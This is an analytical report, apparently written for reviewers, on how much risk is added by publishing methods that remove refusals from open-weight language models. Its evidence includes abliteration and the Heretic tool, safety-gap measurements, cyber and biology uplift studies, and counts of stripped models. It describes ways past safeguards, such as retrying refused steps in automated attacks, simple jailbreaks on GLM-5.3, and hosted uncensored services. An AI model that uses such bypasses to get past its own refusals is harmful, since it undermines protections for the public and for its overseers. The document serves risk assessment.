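Test conditions can also change the result. Many developers supply standard instructions that the model receives before the user's request. In tests by Arditi and colleagues, the success rate on one Llama 2 model was 22.6% with those instructions and 79.9% without them. On a model from another family, the difference was less than five percentage points. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the developer's instructions, so the higher figure is the relevant one for misuse.

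Young found that the choice of test questions could reverse a conclusion. In one model family, the newer release seemed to resist older-style abliteration better on a single set of questions about malicious code, but it resisted less on the public question sets. Some of Young's other conclusions changed with the amount of alteration allowed, or with assumptions about how much results vary between runs. Young had only one run of the newest method for each model.

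With this much freedom, authors can pick conditions that suit them, perhaps without noticing. They also have reasons to want a large improvement over earlier methods in the results section, where it is more impressive, and almost none in the passage on ethics, where that is more reassuring. A reviewer should ask that both passages rely on the same figures.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people want a particular open-weight model without its refusals, for a harmful purpose. At first, 200 of them can get a working version because they know how to adapt earlier methods to the model. Then a researcher publishes a paper on a new method, and the number rises to 300. A programmer turns the paper into an easy-to-use tool, which raises the number to 2,000. Finally, someone uploads weights with the refusals already removed, and the number reaches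 6,000. The other 4,000 never hear about the upload or have no way of running the model.

The paper added 100 people, or 1% of those interested. The tool added 1,700 and the weights added 4,000.

Suppose the same paper, tool and weights are released in the reverse order. Someone who could already remove the refusals uploads the weights first, and 5,980 of the eventual 6,000 people can then get a model without refusals. The other 20 want something the upload doesn't offer, such as a smaller version of the model. The tool comes out next and lets 15 of them get what they want. The paper comes out last and helps the remaining 5.

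| What someone publishes | People added if the paper comes first | People added if the weights come first |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 100 | 5 |
| Easy tool | 1,700 | 15 |
| Ready-made weights | 4,000 | 5,780 |
| Total added | 5,800 | 5,800 |

The paper's contents are the same in both columns, but the number of people it adds falls from 100 to 5. Authors cannot tell which column applies to their paper by looking only at their own methods.

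So far the example has treated the three publications as separate events, though the tool in the first version was built on the paper. A paper can also make it more likely that someone uploads weights. Suppose that without the paper there is a 90% chance that someone uploads a stripped version within a year anyway, and that with the paper the chance is 95%. To keep the sum short, leave out the tool and assume that 6,000 people have access whenever the weights are available. The expected number with access is then:

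- without the paper: 90% of 6,000 plus 10% of 200, which is 5,420
- with the paper: 95% of 6,000 plus 5% of 300, which is 5,715

Publishing the paper adds 295 people, 290 by making an upload more likely and 5 through readers who use the method themselves.

These counts of people don't measure harm, because someone who can follow a technical paper may also be better at using the model afterwards. If each of the 100 people the paper reached first were ten times as likely to cause harm as someone who waited for a download, together they would pose as much risk as 1,000 downloaders.

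### When a new method adds a lot

A new method can matter a great deal when a developer has just released a model and nobody has yet removed its refusals. In the same example, suppose older methods work badly on the new model, so the chance of an upload within the year is 20% without the paper and 80% with it. The paper then raises the expected number of people with access from 1,360 to 4,860, an increase of 3,500 instead of 295.

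For a model that existing tools can handle, the time between its release and the first stripped version may be very short. In 2024, a good stripped version of Llama 3 70B was public after 20 days. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A new method that does the same job on the same model would give people access at most an hour or two earlier, unless its results are much better.

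The period may be longer for the largest models, because fewer people have the equipment. In Tse and colleagues' tiers of misuser, skilled developers have only a single machine and public tools. A method that let a single machine remove a very large model's refusals could make removal possible for many more people, even if professional teams could do it from the start.

A new method also adds a lot when it defeats a defence that had withstood earlier ones. A defence's reputation is not reliable evidence of whether it has held. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. But if independent testers have properly tried the earlier methods and failed, the first method that works gives everyone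 who wants that model access to a version without refusals.

The largest additions in the worked example come when experts are no longer needed, first with the tool and then with the ready-made weights. A new method can have this effect without removing more refusals than an old one. If it works on most models without adjustment, a programmer can build a simple tool around it. A method that needs an expert's judgement for every model is much harder to automate. Reviewers who look mainly at refusal rates will therefore tend to underestimate how much a more convenient method adds.

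A hosted service is easier to use than a tool because its customers don't need any hardware. According to 商傳媒, the start-up that sells the stripped version of GLM-5.3 offers it for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing AI agents, and says that it still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm. Once such a service exists, a paper on removing refusals from the same model adds little for anyone willing to be a customer. The paper can still matter to people who want the blocked content or don't want a company to have a record of their requests.

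A new method adds almost no access if it only reduces remaining refusals from, say, 5% to 2% on models that people can already download with their refusals removed. Someone who gets a refusal from the older version can usually try another model or do without that one answer.

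## Whether refusal was what prevented harm

A publication that gives more people access to a stripped model does harm only if the model helps someone do something they could not have done without it. In the formula for added harm, this is the chance that a person who gets the model because of the publication causes harm because of the model.

Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a company's network, and the model refuses. The refusal prevented harm only if the model could have given useful help and the person could not have got it by rewording the request, trying another model or searching the web. Even with the help, the attack might have failed at a later step.

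An experiment could directly test whether refusals prevent harm. Some volunteers would get a model with its refusals removed, others the same model with its refusals intact, and others only a search engine. Researchers would then compare how well each group did on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. The main studies each cover part of that comparison, and most tested models without human participants.

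### How much refusal holds back

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous capability is exposed when a model's refusals are removed. It tested ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its measure, the safety gap, is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its safeguards.

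The ideal test would have asked each model realistic questions about weapons and compared its answers with those of experts. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measured knowledge and willingness to answer separately.

For knowledge, they used a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are generally harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but they cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The share of correct answers is the model's accuracy. For willingness, they put together 1,111 openly dangerous requests and had another model judge whether each answer complied. They then multiplied the two:

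**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance**

The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, answered about 85% of the biology questions correctly. Models with their safeguards intact typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models with refusal removed complied with up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the largest model a score of about 0.04 before refusal removal (0.85 × 0.05) and about 0.81 after it (0.85 × 0.95), a safety gap of about 0.77. Its real gap may be smaller, because 95% was the highest compliance rate among the models with refusal removed.

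The gap grows with size because larger models are more accurate. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy, so the gap is roughly a model's accuracy multiplied by the rise in its compliance. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, got about 55% of the biology questions right. Even if it answers every dangerous request, many of its answers will be wrong. Raw accuracy understates the difference between small and large models, because guessing among four options gets about 25% right. After correcting for guessing, accuracy was about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest.

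With refusals in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only these versions would see almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which already complied with dangerous requests far more often than related models, so removing its refusals exposed less additional danger.

Refusal was also hardest to remove from the largest model. Dombrowski and colleagues had to fine-tune that model separately and could not abliterate it on a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

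The product of accuracy and compliance leaves out the quality of a model's written answers. On harmless trivia questions, a judge typically rated fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models', although the gap was smaller for larger models. Abliterated models did about as well as the originals. The measure therefore probably overstates how useful the fine-tuned models would be.

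Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy, and that it may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They also tested only two model families, both with fairly basic refusal training. A more serious limitation for judging marginal risk is that the measure doesn't compare a model's answers with what people could find without it. A model that accurately repeats a library textbook gets the same score as one that solves a problem no textbook covers. The safety gap shows that refusal blocked a lot of the information these models could provide, but someone who wanted that information might have found it elsewhere.

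### When ordinary models already help

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, made the missing comparison with web search. In a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each model got one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

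Third parties had removed refusal from two of the 27 models and uploaded them to mainstream sharing sites. These two models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The other models also helped often. Across the pilot, only 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. Compliance rose from 17% when the request mentioned a harmful purpose to 42% when the same request was presented as research.

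Someone who gets an answer from an ordinary model doesn't need a stripped one, so these figures lower the estimated marginal value of refusal removal. If the two stripped models answer about 95% of the time, switching to one raises the chance of an answer from 17% to 95% for a person who openly states a harmful purpose, a gain of 78 percentage points. For a person who claims to be a researcher, the gain is 53 points. The smaller gain is the better guide because anyone seriously planning an attack is likely to lie. Both gains are probably somewhat too low, because the averages used for ordinary models appear to include the two stripped models.

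The gain from removing refusals also depends on the subject. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (how to avoid detection) and about planning with AI agents. If models comply about 95% of the time on every subject once refusals are removed, removal raises compliance by about 75 percentage points for explosives and by less than 30 for operational security.

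Averages across models understate what a misuser can already get, because a misuser can choose which model to use. In the pilot, Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, refused most reliably. A new way to remove refusals from a strict model such as Falcon3 helps a misuser little if an equally capable model will already answer the same request. It helps more if the strict model is the only one good enough for the task.

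Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to each request and graded how much the model's answer added to what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of responses gave real help, unavailable from an ordinary search, with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine of them produced accurate material that someone could act on.

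This is evidence against the common argument that models only repeat what is already online. It also suggests that refusal often didn't prevent models from providing such material. Only two of the models had their safeguards removed, so at least 13 of the 15 that went beyond public information, and at least seven of the nine that gave accurate material, still had their original safeguards.

Tech Against Terrorism gives two reasons why a stripped model could be more valuable. The first is that it leaves no account or log when run on private hardware, and no provider can withdraw it. This is equally true of the same open-weight model with its refusals intact, so this risk comes from releasing the weights. The second is more relevant to refusal removal. For someone who is radicalising alone, small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. An ordinary model might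 interrupt with a refusal or a warning, and a stripped one probably would not. The pilot used single questions, so it did not test this.

It also graded answers, not what people did with them, and two models with refusal removed are too few to show how others would behave. Comparing each of the two with its original would measure what removal added most directly, because a comparison with the average of 25 other models mixes the effect of removal with all the other differences between the models.

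### Hacking with refusals in place

Researchers have tested several leading open-weight models on cyberattacks with their refusals intact, and the refusals rarely interfered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' cyber capabilities since 2023, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

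The estimate is based on 70 short tasks, ranging from what a technically minded beginner could do to what only an expert could, and on a set of simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

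An open-weight model with its refusals removed therefore offers roughly the capabilities that closed models offered several months earlier. Those capabilities may still be new to someone blocked by the closed models' safeguards. The effect of removing refusals depends on how often the open-weight model refused before, and AISI reports that safeguards largely did not impede its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other model, occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

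Occasional refusals could matter more in a long automated attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses one step in twenty at random and that any refusal ends the attempt. It would complete a 32-step attack about 19% of the time. If the attacker's software retries each refused step once, the figure rises to about 92%. An attacker who can write that software gains little from a model with its refusals removed.

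AISI did not test stripped models. A model may also refuse less in an obvious exercise than when someone names a real company as the target. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and says its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

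The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, came to similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6 and its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. It also found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

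In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so in this test the model's ability limited the attack more than its refusals did.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

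Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the difference in ability. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026 and offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that GLM-5.3's results came close to Mythos Preview's. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and found GLM-5.3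 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anthropic also tested the safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, although they add that defenders can benefit from the model too.

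If simple techniques already succeed at least 64% of the time, removing the refusals can raise the success rate by at most 36 percentage points, and where the techniques always succeed, it can't raise the rate at all. So although this model's weak safeguards make releasing its weights more dangerous, they also make a removal method for it less important.

This doesn't apply to a future open-weight model that is equally capable but refuses as reliably as Claude did in these tests. Attackers would get little from such a model until someone removed its refusals, so a method that worked on it could increase the risk substantially.

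Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had kept its own comparable model restricted, so it has an interest in showing that an unrestricted release is dangerous. But Z.ai's own figures show a very capable model. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

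Mythos 5 is the wrong comparison for most misusers, however, because Anthropic provides it only to vetted organisations. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models that anyone can use, because companies monitor and block misuse. He also argues that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing safety training and adding further training. The first argument applies to GLM-5.3 whether or not anyone removes its refusals. The second gives refusal removal a role, but combines it with extra training that adds capability, and a paper on removing refusals doesn't supply that training.

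GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, so a stripped version would reach most hobbyists only through a hosted service.

### From a working exploit to actual damage

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, disputes how much this capability matters. In an October 2026 post, "The cyber risk discourse is broken", Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, and that its weights had been public for over a month. Yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more security incidents, but they would have accelerated an existing trend rather than marked a sudden jump in risk.

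Lambert (2026) revisited this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and more reports of hacking. He largely stood by it, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

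His most useful point for judging refusal removal is that an exploit is only one step towards harm. He cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the page where victims would visit it, find something valuable in the files, and profit from it without getting caught. If those later steps are what usually stop criminals, a better model or one with its refusals removed increases harm less than the exploit tests suggest.

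Saxe also argues that a highly skilled, well-resourced team can already break into any organisation it wants with traditional techniques. He adds that attackers have not transformed their operations, even though AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws as models like Mythos without using them.

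These arguments are stronger for experts than for people who could not find a flaw or write an exploit themselves. A capable model could help such people a great deal, even if it adds little for a professional team. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as lowering the barrier for malicious hackers who want to automate and personalise their attacks, and as costing roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models.

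A month without obvious disaster is also weak evidence. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, victims may not notice or report an attack, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without GLM-5.3. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the world was living on "borrowed time". He attributed the lack of major damage to the fact that most of the important hacks up to then were by security testers and other well-meaning hackers.

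Lambert and his critics are arguing about releasing weights, so neither side directly addresses the risk of publishing removal methods. But on either view, publishing another method for removing GLM-5.3's refusals probably adds little risk. If Lambert is right, other obstacles prevented most of the harm, and those obstacles remain after refusals are removed. If his critics are right, the danger comes from a capable model whose refusals were already easy to get past.

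### Help in a biology laboratory

In biology the possible harm is much larger, so even a small increase in the chance of success matters. The best evidence from human participants is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had the internet but no AI models.

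Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

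The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 could not turn a typical novice into a competent virologist, but it is not evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. A small benefit could also matter if many people tried, or a few kept trying for much longer than the trial lasted.

The trial compared people who had AI models with people who did not, so it did not isolate the effect of refusals. If a model answers freely and still makes little difference, refusals were not limiting novices, and a model of the same ability without refusals would not help them much either. If a model refuses some of the important questions, a version without refusals might have helped novices more than the tested model did. Measuring that difference would require a third group using the same models with refusals removed.

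Open-weight models have also improved since the trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the models in the trial. A current open-weight model with its refusals removed could therefore be more capable than any model the participants used. Overall capability is an imperfect guide to capability in biology, though, because a developer may have filtered hazardous material out of the training data. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured that model's biological capabilities after hostile fine-tuning, but it tested only the model, not people using it in a laboratory.

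Hong and colleagues studied novices, and the result might differ for people with some training. Novices lack practical skills, such as keeping cells alive, that are hard to learn from text. A trained biologist has those skills and may be missing only one piece of specialist knowledge, so a refusal could be the main obstacle for them even if it hardly matters to a novice.

The formula's three groups of actors are based on people's ability to remove refusals, not their ability to do harm. A biologist who cannot program belongs in the group that can only download a model whose refusals others have removed. Such biologists may be rare among downloaders, but they could account for most of that group's risk from biological weapons. An assessor who applies the trial's results for novices to every downloader would overlook them.

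## What happened after methods were published

Most people who use a model with its refusals removed download one someone else made, so the effect of a published method depends heavily on what toolmakers and uploaders do with it. Abliteration is the best case to study because researchers and journalists have documented its development from a research finding into a commercial service.

### From a finding to a paid service

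Models with refusals removed were circulating before abliteration existed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) dates the first acceleration in uploads to mid-2023, around the time Meta released Llama 2. The makers of those early models relied on fine-tuning.

Arditi and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, but they had described the main result online in late April. An abliterated version of Llama 3 70B was public by early May, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a tutorial dated 4 June, about two weeks before the paper appeared. Hobbyists were already using the method by the time the paper came out, so a reviewer's objection in June would have come too late to prevent this.

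For more than a year afterwards, abliteration mostly suited people who could run and adapt somebody else's script. Among the abliterated models that Lin and colleagues found, the makers of 180 named the script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. In late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, the free tool that Financial Times journalists later tried. It automates the work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the company 10a Labs, found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was more than half of the models newly stripped of refusals that month.

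At the end of August 2026, the start-up Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company's co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Customers can add their own content rules, but in September the company had no robust identity checks. It also says it normally stores neither prompts nor answers, which would make abuse harder to investigate. 商傳媒 reports that the US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks do not cover open models.

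Lin and colleagues had already confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored models, and about 70% of the sites charged by subscription or credits. The new service stood out because its underlying model was much better at hacking.

Anthropic made its own abliterated GLM-5.3 for the tests it published in September 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of refusal, while the abliterated one scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability. It also reported getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with "simple techniques", which included abliteration. That range therefore partly measures the effect of refusal removal and doesn't show how often prompts alone would succeed. Removal may make more difference to this model than the range suggests.

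### Counting stripped models

The most widely quoted figures come from NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast on 31 May 2026, which reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj had counted 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one or more versions of a model) eight months earlier. That count was higher because the search covered more than abliteration. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026.

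| Source | Count | What it includes | How the count was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598, published August 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | Started from 1,218 known examples and followed the links between models and training data; a random check of 84 found no errors |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 by 9 September 2025 | Repositories described in terms that suggest missing safeguards | Keyword search, then automatic filtering to keep only language models |
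| Garcia and colleagues | 12,360 from January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets | Keyword search and a list of prolific uploaders; an AI model then sorted 17,727 candidates |
| NPR | About 600 in 2024, over 6,000 by May 2026 | Abliterated models | Hugging Face's own listings |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 in July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with Heretic | Tags on Hugging Face |

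Each source counted something different, so these figures do not form a growth curve. Only NPR's pair allows a comparison over time, and it shows a tenfold rise. Hugging Face as a whole grew less than fivefold over a somewhat longer period, from about 700,000 models in June 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, to 3.27 million public repositories in a November 2026 scan reported by Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Abliterated models therefore spread faster than models in general, but they remain only around 0.2% of the total.

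Two-thirds of the repositories that Garcia and colleagues found are compressed copies, which let a model run on an ordinary computer. Making a copy does not remove any more refusals, but it widens access and keeps the model available if the original disappears. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. A large count can therefore reflect the work of a few people with automated software. One account, for example, used Heretic on 72 families of models in 79 days.

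Some entries are not stripped models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also picks up models built for interactive fiction. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model from Mistral that had no safeguards to remove. Other entries are only partly stripped. A selection of modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones.

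Download counts are also a poor measure of misuse. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model from Alibaba. Hugging Face does not publish how many people account for its download figures. Someone who rents a new cloud machine every day may download the same model every day, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Some downloaders are themselves victims, since the malicious files in Faisal's report included two supposedly uncensored models that carried a program for taking over Windows computers.

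Above all, neither figure separates criminals from other users. People download these models to avoid overrefusal, write erotic fiction, test security or satisfy their curiosity. The number of repositories could rise tenfold without giving many would-be criminals new access, for instance if the new uploads were copies of models that people could already get. A single upload could also give many of them new access if it were the first usable version of a much better model.

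### Recorded misuse

Lin and colleagues made the most detailed study of how uncensored models are used in crime. Of the 52 websites they confirmed, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had found prompts there associated with child sexual abuse. The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 of which concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users advised people who wanted to build their own application instead of paying for one.

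This is good evidence that criminals are interested in uncensored models, but much of it has little to do with abliteration. The model that the 52 websites used most often dates from 2023, before anyone had described the method. Two of the criminal chatbots advertised on the forums claimed to run on GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021 that nobody had trained to refuse.

Estimates of how many programs are malicious also vary widely. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had found 229 such applications and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be malicious. The two studies covered different periods and defined malice differently. The 25% figure deserves more caution because Garcia and colleagues relied on an AI classifier without checking it against human judgement, whereas Lin and colleagues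 had two security professionals read each entry. The publication of a malicious program also doesn't mean that anyone has used it to cause harm.

NPR's report describes individual users. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It is unclear from the claim which model the person used, whether it had ever been trained to refuse, or whether its answers were any good. Researchers at Alice, an AI security company, found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended Heretic. This is the clearest recorded link between an abliteration tool and somebody with a criminal purpose, though it shows only a recommendation.

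The most serious cases appear in a tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. But the tracker covers AI tools in general, so its totals don't measure the harm from models whose refusals were removed. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. A link to a death also doesn't show that the attack would have failed without AI.

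The record links refusal removal to services, programs and advice aimed at wrongdoers. It does not show that refusal removal enabled a particular attack that would otherwise have failed, let alone that a particular paper did. Wright quotes Anthropic as saying that state and non-state actors will probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm, but this is a forecast.

The record has a gap because nobody monitors models running on private computers. Anthropic can report that people tried to use Claude for weapons development because they did so on Anthropic's own systems. Investigators could learn more from seized computers, since many models with refusals removed have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their file names. They would still have to find out whether the offender could have got the same help from an ordinary model or a web search.

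### Whether the paper caused the spread

The strongest evidence that the 2024 finding mattered is that people adopted it. Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models, compared with 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. The first figure is probably too low, because some of the compressed copies descend from abliterated models. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those stripped of refusals in other ways, according to a research consortium funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and cited by NPR.

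This shows that the finding changed how people strip models. It is harder to tell whether it changed how many people have a stripped model. Sokhansanj found the fastest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper and the first tutorials, as one would expect if they had caused it. But earlier bursts had followed the release of popular new models, and more such models came out in 2024. Those releases could also explain the growth, because good open models give people a reason to remove refusals, whichever method they use.

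From January 2024 until Heretic's release, people uploaded an average of 89 newly stripped models a month, excluding copies. Over the next four and a half months, the average was 338, an increase of 249. Garcia and colleagues report that Heretic accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, about 183 models a month came from Heretic and 155 came from other methods, which is 66 above the earlier average of 89. On this rough estimate, Heretic directly accounts for at most 183 of the extra 249 models a month, or about three-quarters. Its contribution is smaller if some of its users would otherwise have used an older script.

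The number of people uploading stripped models also rose after Heretic's release, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Some of them would probably have started anyway, but so large an increase in a few months suggests that the tool reached people the paper and scripts had not.

Developers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic was released, and Garcia and colleagues link it to software that had made models easier to install and run. People who only download models may therefore have gained access more because of that software than because of any advance in refusal removal.

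If Arditi and colleagues had not published their finding, thousands of models with refusal removed would probably still exist today, because fine-tuning worked, had become cheap and already had a community behind it. If another team had found the method a few months later, the delay might not have held up the removal tool Heretic, which appeared about a year and a half after the finding first became public. For most of that time, all that was needed was someone willing to build a convenient tool. But Heretic was based on the finding, and nobody had made an equally popular tool for fine-tuning. The paper most likely brought cheap, automated removal forward by some months and made it somewhat more common than it would have been. There is too little evidence to say how many months, or how many additional people got a working model as a result.

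Researchers could better measure the effect of publishing the next method if it works on some model families but not others. They could compare how quickly new versions with refusals removed appear in each group before and after publication. General growth in the number of uploaders would affect both groups, so a jump only in the group where the method works would suggest that publication caused it. Researchers would have to choose the models in advance and account for differences in popularity.

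The people closest to this history disagree about it. Arditi told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn." 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Arditi wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits, where people could study how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This proposal is for future work and leaves open whether publishing in 2024 was a mistake.

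Weidmann defends removing refusals without reservation. He told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more, and told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and says that most of the demand for models with refusals removed comes from legitimate research.

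Weidmann may be right about most of the demand, although he offers no figures, and the largest category of application that Garcia and colleagues found was the general chatbot. But a tool that most people use harmlessly can still add to total harm, depending on what the remaining users could have done without it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but that this is some way from offering such models to everybody without restriction. The history of abliteration supports his concern, which applies more to uploaded models and easy tools than to research papers.

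### Small reductions that add up

Defending each publication separately can overlook their combined effect. Suppose it takes 100 hours to remove refusals from a certain model, and ten successive publications each cut the remaining work by 20%. Each author could truthfully describe their own contribution as modest, but the job would take 80 hours after the first publication and about 11 after the tenth (100 × 0.8¹⁰).

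| Publication | Hours of work left | Reduction from the one before | Reduction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 41 | 20% | 59% |
| Seventh | 21 | 20% | 79% |
| Tenth | 11 | 20% | 89% |

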